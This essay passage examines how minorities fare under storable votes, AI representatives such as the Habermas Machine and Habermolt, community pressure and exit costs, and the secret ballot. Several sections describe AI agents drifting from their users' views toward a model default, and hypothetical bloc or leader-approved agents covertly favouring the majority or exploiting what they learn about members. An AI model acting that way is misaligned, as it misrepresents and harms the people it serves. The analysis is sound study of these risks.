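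Laboratory experiments suggest that people can use storable votes without working out the best strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that participants' strategies differed from the theory's predictions, but participants generally cast more votes on decisions they cared about more. Their total payoffs came very close to the prediction. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) tested groups with a fixed majority and minority. The minority won about as often as the theory predicted, mostly when it cared strongly and the majority didn't, so its gains reduced the group's overall payoff little, if at all.

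Evidence from a real election is more modest. In *Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (2010), Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues asked voters in Columbia University's 2006 student elections where they would have cast one extra vote, then used the answers to simulate many elections. When the minority cared particularly strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95 percent of the cases where it won. Because the extra votes were hypothetical, the students had no reason to act strategically, as organised communities would.

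Casella and Macé conclude that letting people shift their own votes between decisions, as storable votes do, is more promising than letting them trade votes with each other. Storable votes can still harm third parties, because any vote that changes a result affects everyone. But 21 members of C could no longer vote for P in exchange for its supporters' votes on a harbour. They could only save their own votes for the harbour, and P would still fail by 130 to 149 if everybody else cast one vote.

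## What tests of AI representatives show about minority views

Coalitions and storable votes help dissenters only if their agents state their views correctly. Daniel's agent won't find him allies against P if it describes him as mildly in favour of it. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems represent people in group decisions, but most of the tests are small and few measure what happens to minorities.

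### One statement for a whole group

The Habermas Machine, the best-known system of this kind, represents a whole group, as a bloc agent would. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning draft. Members then write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement by the same process.

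More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, and they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Tessler and colleagues also compared the texts numerically to see whose opinions the statements resembled. Successful statements respected the majority's position but also included dissenting views, and the revisions incorporated criticisms from the minority.

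This is encouraging about whether dissenters' views are considered. It shows much less about whether dissenters get what they want, because a statement can acknowledge every objection to P and still support P. They also depend on the majority in the simulated election. Suppose community A has two drafts, one that supports P bluntly and one that adds protections for the people P would harm. If all 40 dissenters prefer the milder draft, it still needs at least 11 of the other 60 members to win, and with none of them it loses 60 to 40.

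Tessler and colleagues returned to the subject in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, which is that mass participation, thoughtful discussion and political equality are hard to combine. They think AI mediators could help with all three, but that this will take more empirical, technical and theoretical work. One obstacle to mass participation is that people still have to read drafts, write criticisms and come back for the next round.

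### Agents that write opinions for their users

Personal agents could do this work while their users are away. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At set intervals, it looks through the open discussions, joins those that its notes seem to cover, and writes a short opinion for her. Agents can also propose statements for the whole group, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The website combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks any proposal that beats every other one head to head. At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

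Low and colleagues checked whether the opinions reflected different people by converting them into vectors and calculating how similar the opinions in each discussion were. A score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, from its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| Unknown method, by an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
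| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled each other more than those based on an interview. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same four words, although almost all of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Agents hosted elsewhere probably used a wider range of models, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from one model. Opinions from agents with longer notes were slightly more similar to the rest (a correlation of 0.15).

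The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, and people who complete an interview on a topic may already have more distinctive views about it. The score also reflects shared wording, so two opinions can score as similar while recommending different things. Still, the website instructs its agents to give the user's view instead of their own, to avoid hedging, and to admit when their notes give no clear answer. If these instructions don't prevent convergence, a community can't rely on similar instructions in its agents' mandates.

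#### Whose statement wins

Low and colleagues also tested whether letting agents write and rank the proposals produces a better group statement than asking one model to summarise all the opinions. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each user's notes and opinion and decided which of two statements represented that user better. A method's representativeness is the share of verdicts that favoured it over the plain summary, excluding those that changed when the statements swapped places. The judges also rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on each statement. The table shows four of the ten methods, with GPT's figure before Claude's.

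| Method | Representativeness | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary by one model | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Summary by one model told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank the statements | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes statements with strong positions, agents rank them | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |

Both judges found the agents' own statements the most representative, but they disagreed about how large the advantage was and reached opposite verdicts on the summary meant to be specific. The test covered only ten discussions, and the agents' statements had developed over weeks on the website, whereas the other methods produced theirs in one go.

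Even the favourable scores show little about how well dissenters are served, because they count every user equally. If all 60 members of the majority preferred a statement for A to the plain summary, and all 40 dissenters preferred the summary, the statement would score 0.60, almost the same as the 0.62 from the GPT judge. The last method in the table looked for positions that a substantial minority or a slim majority holds passionately. It did badly, which is unsurprising when the score rewards broad appeal.

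How the website handles new proposals may also disadvantage dissenters. Each new proposal starts in the middle of every existing agent's ranking and stays there until the agent next reviews the list. If A's dissenters propose a statement late in a discussion, even the agents of people who would rank it first give it only moderate support for a while.

#### Users seldom check

Users can edit their agent's opinions at any time, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that may have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose website-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Users were absent when the agents wrote, and many probably never read the opinions, so the small number of revisions may not mean that the agents made few mistakes.

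The few corrections show what can go wrong. Some users softened absolute claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration their agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point in its new draft but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

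A correction usually updates the agent's notes, which improves its later opinions but doesn't change those it already gave in similar discussions. If an agent misstated a dissenter's view in 20 negotiations and she corrected one, she would have to find and fix the other 19 herself. In real negotiations, some of the resulting deals might already be binding.

### Why drift towards a default view hurts some dissenters most

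Low and colleagues suspect that a model's own default view on a topic comes through in place of what it knows about the user. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use a simple formula for this. If a member's true position is θ and the model's default is μ, her agent will on average state the position

θ′ = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount she reveals to the agent. The error is (1 − λ) times the distance between θ and μ. At the same λ, someone twice as far from the default is therefore misrepresented by twice as much.

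In the example of the partial law, 60 members of A want 0 and 40 want 10. Suppose the model's default is 2 and λ is one half for every member. The agents then report 1 for each majority member and 6 for each dissenter. If the community averages these reports, its position is 3, instead of the 4 it would reach with accurate reports. Each dissenter's squared loss rises from 36 to 49, but each majority member's falls from 16 to 9, so the majority has little reason to complain about the inaccuracy.

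A vote can make the effect worse. Suppose each agent votes for whichever end of the scale is closer to the position it worked out for its member. If λ is below 0.375, the dissenters' reported position falls below 5 and their agents vote with the majority. The count is then 100 to 0, and nobody can tell that A was divided. The same error would stop personal agents from building a coalition, because A's dissenters and B's would both appear to support P.

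The group that loses most is the one furthest from the model's default, which isn't always the minority in its own community. If the default in this example were 8, the average would be 6, so the dissenters would gain and the majority would lose. Members of a strict religious community who hold more common secular views might benefit in this way. A member with an unusual reading of scripture probably wouldn't, because few of the model's training texts would contain it.

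Discussion between agents can add to the problem. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's default as they debated. An agent that starts with the right position may therefore lose it during a long negotiation.

#### The cost of being understood

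A member can reduce the error by telling her agent more, but this takes time and means giving up some privacy. Chen and colleagues model this choice for two people whose agents' stated positions are averaged into a decision. Each person wants the decision to be close to her own view but also wants to limit what she reveals. In their model, nobody reveals everything, because the burden of sharing the last details outweighs the benefit. People whose views are close enough to the default reveal nothing.

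The formulas in their simulations give the results below for a member whose partner already agrees with the default. The last column shows how great the burden of taking part in person would have to be before delegating became the better choice for her.

| Her distance from the default | Share she reveals | Distance her agent states | Cost of revealing it | Delegating is better if taking part costs more than |
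|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 81% | 2.44 | 1.68 | 2.60 |

The member furthest from the default gets the most accurate agent, but only because she works hardest at it. If the burden of taking part in person is 2, the first two members should delegate and the third should take part herself. This weakens the case for personal agents as a service to people with unusual views, although Chen and colleagues expect better AI to make those views easier to reveal.

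The model also assumes that people put in the effort when it is worthwhile. Revisions on the Habermolt website are rare, which makes this doubtful. If most dissenters give their agents no more information than anyone else does, λ is about the same for everyone and the largest errors fall on the people furthest from the default.

People who agree have a further reason to say too little. Chen and colleagues show that two members on opposite sides of the default reveal more than two on the same side, because opponents try to stop each other from shifting the decision. Two members on the same side can each rely on the other's agent to shift it in the direction they both want. A's 40 dissenters may also be tempted to rely on each other, and if each leaves the explaining to the other 39, their agents will understate the view they share.

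### Satisfaction and accuracy

Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to represent people in searches for consensus, and found that the models could come close to the paper's standard of equal expected payoffs. To apply that standard fully, researchers need to compare the same decision with and without the agent, but most studies instead ask people how they liked the process.

Anthis and colleagues tested AI representatives with 746 people, using quotas to match the American population. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI policy, such as privacy or deepfakes. Each person went through three processes in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people. With a personal agent, the participant had a short interview and the agent joined the discussion in their place. In the third process, a single AI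 interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, drawing on that interview and four simulated ones.

| Process | Mean satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Direct discussion | 7.6 |
| Personal agent | 6.9 |
| Single AI | 6.1 |

People therefore preferred having their own agent to having one AI decide for everyone, but they liked speaking for themselves best. Anthis and colleagues report that personal agents closed 68 percent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer questionnaire about satisfaction. On the ratings in the table, personal agents closed a little over half of the gap. Fairness ratings for personal agents and direct discussion were closer and did not differ significantly.

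Participants generally thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately. But their answers about accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between personal agents and direct discussion, so people seem to value taking part for other reasons. One person felt that their agent "was steamrolled". People also changed their own views more when they took part, moving an average of 15.4 percent of their preferred budget between priorities after a direct discussion, compared with 13.9 percent after sending an agent. A member who always sends an agent may therefore miss arguments that would have changed her mind, or the chance to change other people's minds.

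Anthis and colleagues don't report whether dissenters, the people far from the group's average, were less satisfied or ended up with budgets further from what they wanted. Each participant also got a random topic for each process, so the study can't show whether a participant would have obtained the same budget by speaking for herself.

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to results. In an experiment by Zhu et al., 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The experimenters privately assigned each person a value for each colour, so they could measure everyone's gains exactly. Participants preferred an AI that advised them on each move, but they gained most on average when they could hand the move to a delegate. About half of the delegates' advantage went to players who didn't use one, because they received better offers. The increase in the groups' total gains was not statistically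 significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the pattern is real, community members who choose the type of representation they like best may not get the best results.

### Which agents get their way

Anthis and colleagues found very little conflict when simulated people's agents wrote policies in words. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the participating agents always agreed at the earliest possible point. Afterwards, 90 percent of the simulated people recognised the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy. But 69 percent also recognised it in a policy from a group they had not belonged to, so part of this success came from the similarity of the policies. A list of up to ten rules can also include one for almost everyone, whereas in budgets and votes on P, more for one side means less for the other.

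The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget and ran 5,947 simulated five-agent deliberations. They measured a person's influence by the overlap between the budget she wanted and the group's final budget. If she wanted 70 percent for one priority and 10 percent for each of the other three, and the group chose an equal split, the overlap would be 55 percent. For someone who wanted a 30/30/20/20 split, it would be 90 percent. The average overlap can therefore be high even when a person with unusual priorities gets a poor result.

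The researchers randomly varied the instructions that each simulated person gave her agent. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated their person's preferred numbers or spoke later in each round. Appeals to logic did no better than appeals to emotion. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

In a second set of 6,000 simulations, which used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget overlapped with what a person wanted by an average of 75.0 percent in groups that included her agent and 68.8 percent in groups that didn't. Being represented added about 6 points. Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these two effects are additive, changing from the shortest and most cooperative messages to the longest and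 least cooperative adds about 6.5 points, roughly as much as being represented.

This is a problem for dissenters who don't know how to instruct an agent or don't want to seem difficult. If their agents are brief and polite while the majority's are wordy and stubborn, they could lose most of the benefit of having their own agents. Equal limits on length and a random speaking order would help, but a limit on stubbornness is harder to define and could silence a member who refuses to compromise for moral reasons. A single bloc agent avoids this contest between members, but it can still favour those who write the longest answers when it asks for their views.

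### Agents for members who stay away

Members often miss votes, and an agent could vote for them. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* with 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority. The group made 50 decisions in a row, choosing one of five options each time. The researchers compared full turnout, partial turnout, and partial turnout with a delegate for each absent voter. Each delegate used its voter's past choices to estimate how much weight she put on features such as cost, then used these weights to predict which options she would approve. Because each delegate learned from one person's votes, it could not drift towards a language model's default view.

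The researchers tested ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, and three rules that take past decisions into account. One of these, Perpetual Consensus, gives every voter one unit of weight at the start and one more after each decision. The supporters of the winning option then lose 20 units between them, one for each voter in the group. If the majority of 14 wins, each of its members loses about 1.4 units, and if the minority of 6 wins, each loses about 3.3. If the two groups always disagree, the minority wins 3 decisions in 10 over the long run. A's dissenters would win 4 in 10, the same share as under the weighted lottery but without the risk of a long unlucky run.

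Absences upset this balance under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule called Perpetual Quota. People waited longer between decisions they approved of, and influence was distributed less equally. Delegates brought both measures close to their full-turnout levels, and the results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the decisions, which left the delegates too few past votes to learn from. The third rule, Perpetual Phragmén, was less affected by absences.

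Under approval voting, delegates had the opposite effect on the minority. With partial turnout, the minority could win when many majority members were away at once. When everybody votes, in person or by delegate, the majority wins almost every time. The minority probably loses little from this if absences are random. If each of the 20 voters has an even chance of staying away and the two groups always disagree, the 6 minority voters outnumber the 14 majority voters only about 2 percent of the time. In A, 40 dissenters would outnumber 60 majority members about as rarely.

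However, people are more likely to vote when they care, so absences are seldom random and dissenters could lose far more. If three quarters of A's dissenters vote against P but only 30 percent of the majority vote, the dissenters win 30 to 18. With a delegate for every absent member, they lose 60 to 40. Low turnout lets people who care strongly outweigh people who don't, much as storable votes do, and universal delegation removes this advantage. But some dissenters stay away because they fear their community's reaction, and a delegate that votes in secret would help them.

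The simulation also favoured the delegates, because simulated voters chose by weighing the same features that the delegates used to predict their choices, with a little random noise. Real members sometimes vote on a new kind of question or change their minds about an old one. A delegate that relies on past votes would then represent a dissenter's earlier views, which is most serious for someone who has only recently begun to disagree.

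### Losing and still accepting the result

Dissenters will lose some decisions under any arrangement, so it matters whether they accept the result. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. The researchers asked 181 American workers to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told every participant that the group had decided against them, although the decisions were simulated.

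An AI had earlier interviewed about half of the participants aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers let about half see a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. This produced four groups: people who had both, only the interview, only the display, or neither.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Display alone | Interview alone |
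|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | no significant effect |
| Understanding of the decision | +0.77 | no significant effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

The display also made people somewhat more willing to abide by the decision (+0.34), but neither this effect nor the effect on feeling heard was significant at the 5 percent level. The display barely changed people's support for the policies. Participants seem to have accepted losses more readily because they understood their opponents better, without coming to agree with them.

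The interview made people feel heard but didn't make them trust the decision. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an interview but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who gave an interview felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. A personal agent that interviews a dissenter at length might describe her views more accurately, as the Habermolt results suggest, but also leave her more disappointed when she loses.

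The experiment also shows that a community could easily win dissenters' trust without treating them any better. Trust rose even though the researchers had fixed the result in advance and chosen the profiles in each display so that their average opinion matched it. People who supported a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly supported it. A bloc agent controlled by A's majority could use a similar display to get the 40 dissenters to accept a deal that gave them nothing, so their trust in the process is weak evidence that it was fair to them.

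## Community pressure on dissenters and the cost of leaving

A dissenter may also accept a result because she could lose friends, work or family if she objected. Her community's power to pressure her depends partly on what the state and other communities let it control, so a bargain with them can change her situation even if none of its terms mention her.

### How more autonomy can hurt members

Governments often give minorities control over some of their own affairs so that the majority's customs don't overwhelm theirs. In *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000), the legal scholar Shachar points out that this policy can also expose some members to systematic mistreatment by their own group. She calls this the paradox of multicultural vulnerability, and her main example is family law. Communities guard their marriage rules closely because the rules determine who belongs. The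 same rules decide who gets the house, the children and financial support after a divorce, and they often favour men. A wife who leaves can lose all three and have little to live on.

Shachar describes an Israeli case that shows how a member can end up with no court to hear her claim. A Muslim woman asked a sharia court to declare who was the father of her daughter, born outside marriage. The court held that it could not order child support without a marriage and suggested a civil court. The civil court replied that only a sharia court could rule on a Muslim's paternity. Israel's Supreme Court did not overturn the religious ruling but let the civil court hear the claim for support.

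The tribunal deal offered to Ruth's community would deliberately create the same danger. The deal is also tempting for both negotiators, since the secular movement can offer the community autonomy while giving up very little by letting a tribunal rule on other people's divorces. The burden falls on members like Ruth. One view of group rights would forbid the trade. As *Group rights and shared interests* explains it, a right that members hold jointly can't be a right against any of them, because nobody holds rights against herself. Ruth's community could then claim a burial ground from outsiders, but it could not claim power over Ruth.

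### What a community owes its internal minorities

Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argued that minorities within a minority group keep their rights against the group. The best objection is that a small church, unlike a state, has no prisons and its members can leave, so it may not need the limits we place on governments. Green answered that leaving a religion or culture is so painful that staying does not prove consent.

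The political theorist Chandran Kukathas puts much more weight on the freedom to leave. In a 1992 article, and again in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?* (2001), he argued that groups have no rights of their own. Their authority comes from individuals' freedom to associate, and lasts only while members go along with it and can leave. In his view, the state should neither support a group nor reform it. His position still limits community leaders. He approves of British courts annulling forced marriages, and he would give a group's authorities no official recognition, which seems to rule out a tribunal whose judgments the state enforces.

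Shachar's main objection is that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. They may lack money, language skills, outside contacts and confidence, and a state that stays out of the group's affairs won't provide these. Most members were also born into the group and never chose to join. Kukathas concedes that elites will usually dominate and that families will bully daughters into marriages. He replies that elites can also take control of a stronger state, and that even well-meant intervention can be terrible. Australian governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families, supposedly for the children's benefit. This is a powerful argument against letting officials remake a culture, but a much weaker one against paying for a lawyer or a place to stay so that members are more able to leave.

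Okin (1999) argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that liberal states should stop protecting cultures that subordinate women. She thought women in a strongly patriarchal minority might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, reformed itself. Much of the control over these women happens at home, where formal legal rights may not protect them. Shachar objects that Okin's position makes women choose between their rights and their culture, although many both value their community and suffer from it. It also overlooks women who reinterpret scripture and change their traditions from within.

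Okin could answer that a woman raised to expect little may defend her own subordination. Kukathas thinks this argument risks ignoring what women say they want. A more promising reply is Okin's proposal that younger women, whom elders have not co-opted, should have representatives in negotiations over group rights. This would resemble giving a minority its own sub-agent. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, wrote that the proposal "smacks just a little of 'divide and rule'". That complaint is fair if outsiders choose the representatives, but weaker if the women choose them.

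#### Dividing jurisdiction

Shachar's own solution, in her 2001 book *Multicultural Jurisdictions*, is to give neither the state nor the community full control. In the chapter *Transformative accommodation*, she describes the two as competing for the loyalty of people who belong to both. Each field of law would be split. A religious tribunal might decide whether Ruth is still married, for instance, while a civil court divided the property. Members would also have clearly defined ways out. If the tribunal treated women badly, it would lose cases and influence, which should give its judges a reason to reform.

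Critics doubt that a woman under family pressure can choose her court freely. The review *Individual Vulnerability and Cultural Transformation* praises Shachar's focus on vulnerable members but says she overestimates how well her design would work.

Evidence from Israel partly supports her. Since 2001, Muslim wives there have been able to claim maintenance in either a sharia court or a civil family court. Hleihel, Shahar and Yefet (2024), in *Transforming “Transformative Accommodation”*, compared almost 500 sharia decisions with 75 civil ones. The sharia courts had begun to raise awards when threatened with competition, and they went on to develop interpretations that favoured women. But the civil courts, which also had to apply Islamic law, interpreted it conservatively and to women's disadvantage, contrary to what women's groups had expected.

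Civil courts seldom publish such decisions, and the researchers got many of the ones they studied from lawyers and litigants, so the sample may not be typical. The reform also differed from Shachar's scheme because it added a second court without a second body of law. Still, it suggests that dissenters should check how an outside court would treat them before they fight for access to it.

### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

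Being free to leave does not help a dissenter who wants to belong. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged the membership rule of her Native American tribe in New Mexico. The 1939 rule admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Martinez had married a Navajo in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation, spoke the tribe's language, Tewa, and took part in its life. As non-members, they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office, and if their mother died, they would have no right to inherit her home or stay on the reservation.

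Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule. When that failed, she sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge upheld the rule, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditions would keep their culture alive, since they had to live with the result. The appeals court reversed, noting that the rule was fairly new and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran.

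The Supreme Court ruled against Martinez by seven votes to one without deciding whether the rule was fair. Justice Marshall, who also wrote the opinion in *Emporium Capwell*, held that the Act let people ask a federal court to review their detention by a tribe but did not let them bring civil suits like hers, so she would have to rely on the tribe's own institutions.

The argument for tribal self-government is stronger than the usual case for leaving a private association alone. Tribes governed themselves before the United States existed, and a tribe that can't define its membership may not survive as a separate political community. The Pueblo had only about 1,350 members. The Court also worried that poor tribes could not afford to defend lawsuits in distant federal courts, whose judges knew little about their customs. Congress had considered broader federal review and rejected it after tribes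 objected, and it could still change the law. Outside governments haven't always treated women better, either. Shachar notes that Canada's federal government imposed membership rules that discriminated against indigenous women.

Justice White identified the weakness in this argument in his dissent. At Santa Clara, the council that made the membership rule also acted as the court, so Martinez could appeal only to the people she was complaining about. White thought a right without an independent way to enforce it might be meaningless.

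An appeal can go to a court shared by several communities instead of to an outside power. Some tribes in the American Southwest have used an intertribal court of appeals, whose judges are more likely than outside judges to understand tribal custom but don't answer to any single council. Value communities that bargain for autonomy could set up a similar court. The Martinez children would still need a right to use such a court, because one open only to members would shut out the people whose membership was in dispute.

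### How far a community can push before a member leaves

Suppose life outside the community is worth 10 to a dissenter and the cost of leaving is 7. She will stay as long as life inside is worth at least 10 − 7 = 3. If it is worth 8 to her now, the community can make her worse off by up to 5 before she leaves. In general, the least she will accept is V − c, where V is the value of life outside and c is the cost of leaving. Deals and allies can both change this minimum.

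| Situation | Life outside | Exit cost | Floor | What the community can take from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A deal gives the community control over divorce and property | 10 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Other communities promise not to take in people who leave | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Allies lend her money and a room | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Allies also offer her work and company outside | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

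A bloc agent can exploit this margin whenever it decides what to concede. If each of A's 40 dissenters has a margin of 5, the agent can give away things worth up to 5 to each of them, or 200 in total, without losing a member. Even an agent that isn't hostile to dissenters will do this if it seeks the best deal for the majority and counts dissenters only if they might leave.

The agent can also seek deals that lower the floor, as in the second and third rows. Such a deal may change nothing in a dissenter's life on the day the communities sign it, leaving her gain over the disagreement point at zero. But she has lost 2 points of protection, and the community can take advantage of that later.

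#### Members with different exit costs

Now suppose that half of A's dissenters have an exit cost of 7 and half have one of 3, so their floors are 3 and 7. Suppose also that the majority gains whatever these members lose, and that it loses 4 in dues, work and bargaining weight for each member who leaves. If it takes 1 from each dissenter, nobody leaves and it gains 40. If it takes 5 from each, the more mobile half leave, so it gains 100 from those who stay but loses 80 from the departures, for a net gain of 20. The majority's best uniform policy is therefore the mild one, and dissenters who can't leave easily are treated better because others can.

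This protection disappears if the agent knows which members are trapped and which are mobile. It can then take 5 from each trapped member and 1 from each mobile one, for a total of 120. It could do this through fees, housing or posts, even if the main law treats everyone alike. A bloc agent that interviews members at length to represent them better may learn what it needs for this, such as who has savings and who has relatives outside. Members should ask for a rule that keeps such information out of the agent's bargaining, and for an auditor who can check that the agent follows it.

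#### What allies can change

Personal agents could help dissenters raise their floors without anyone leaving. Suppose the 80 dissenters in A and B set up a fund that pays 3 towards the exit costs of any contributor who leaves. If four leave in a year, the fund needs 12, or 0.15 per contributor. Yet the floor rises by 3 for all 80, because each of them could use the fund. But if all 40 contributors from A left at once, the fund would need 120, or 1.5 per contributor, and A's leaders might act on the assumption that it could not pay.

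Leaving a community can bring losses that no fund could cover. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada denied former members of a Hutterite colony a share of its property. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church, and because Hutterites hold everything in common, the men had nothing of their own after years of work. Allies could have replaced some of the money but not the life the men had known since childhood, which a person can lose by leaving even when nobody punishes them for it.

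#### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied the choice between leaving, which he called exit, and complaining, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes leaders listen. This fits the model, since a higher floor leaves leaders less to take. But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality and would complain most effectively may be the first to leave.

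The 40 dissenters show how this can happen. If the 20 who can easily leave do so, the agent has no reason to stop at their floor of 7 and can push the others down to 3. The opposition also shrinks from 40 of 100 members to 20 of 80. Leaders may welcome these departures. Hirschman mentioned Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile. Dissenters who plan to stay should therefore prefer help with leaving that everyone can use, such as a common fund, over help that suits only the young or well-off.

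Exit doesn't always silence those who remain. Hirschman later wrote that mass departures from East Germany in 1989 encouraged others to protest at home. He also thought loyalty could be useful because attached members stay long enough to try to change the group, but in the model the same attachment lets the community take more from them.

### Pressure on members with personal agents

A personal agent gives a dissenter a voice outside her community's control, so leaders who object to that have a reason to control the agent. They could ask to see its instructions. Making disclosure voluntary wouldn't protect her. If 50 of the 60 supporters of P in A publish their instructions, the other 50 members include all 40 dissenters. A member who keeps hers private then has an 80 percent chance of being a dissenter, up from 40 percent, and may be asked what she is hiding.

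Secrecy works best if members cannot prove what they told their agents. Online voting has the same problem, so Estonia lets people who vote online vote again later and counts only the last vote. Someone who votes with a relative watching can then replace that vote in private. A member could likewise show her elders one set of instructions and change it that evening. But her agent may already have made a binding deal by then, and other parties will hesitate to deal with agents whose instructions change so easily.

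Leaders could also allow only agents they have approved. There is a precedent in Israel, where a rabbinical committee has approved "kosher" mobile phones for ultra-Orthodox Jews since the mid-2000s. The phones block most online content and have recognisable numbers, and some schools have required parents to use them. Many users want such a phone, and some may also want an agent that shares their religious outlook.

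An agent approved by a community's leaders might appear to represent one member but favour the majority. The leaders could make the majority's position the default in Chen and colleagues' formula. The agent of a dissenter who revealed little about her views would then vote with the majority. She may never notice, since few users on Habermolt revised what their agents had written.

#### Guessing from behaviour

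Even if nobody else sees a member's instructions, the agent's bargaining can reveal them. Suppose a dissenter's agent rejects 60 percent of the deals the leaders back, and a majority member's agent rejects 20 percent. After one rejection, the chance that a member of A is a dissenter rises from 40 to 67 percent. If the agent's decisions are independent, the chance rises to 86 percent after two rejections in a row and 95 percent after three.

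Leaders who punish members after a single rejection would be wrong a third of the time. These mistakes could make the pressure worse, because majority members with ordinary doubts about a deal would have a reason to tell their agents to accept it, and any agent that still rejected a deal would stand out more. A dissenter could protect herself by telling her agent to accept some deals that she dislikes, but she would lose part of what the agent was supposed to win for her.

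### What the secret ballot changed

Voters once faced similar pressure from landlords and employers, and secret voting greatly reduced it. In Chile before 1958, parties printed their own ballot papers, so landowners could easily check how their workers voted. The state then introduced a single official ballot. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, found that right-wing parties had been stronger where more workers depended on landlords, and that this difference disappeared after the reform.

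The secret ballot also had effects that reformers may not have wanted. *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates* (Heckelman, 1995) estimated that it lowered turnout in American elections for governor by about seven percentage points, probably because parties stopped paying for votes they couldn't verify. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) found that parties in rural New York began paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home. They could do this because a secret ballot hides a person's choice but not whether she voted. Similarly, a community that can't read an agent's instructions could still reward members who have no agent.

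A secret ballot protects voters only if they believe it is secret. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey in which a quarter of Americans did not believe their votes were secret. A dissenter who doubts her agent's secrecy may likewise give it the instructions her leaders want, even if the agent would never reveal them.

Some secrecy harms others. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought a vote affects other people and voters should answer for it. A majority could object in the same way to a member who secretly helps outsiders defeat her community's plans. The objection has some weight among equals, but much less if the majority controls her home or job.

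#### Why bargains are harder to hide

A binding bargain usually has to name its parties, whereas officials can count votes without knowing who cast them. Whoever trades with Daniel needs to know whether he kept his promise, and a court enforcing that promise needs to know who must keep it. Many promises also require visible acts, such as speaking at a meeting or sending a child to another school.

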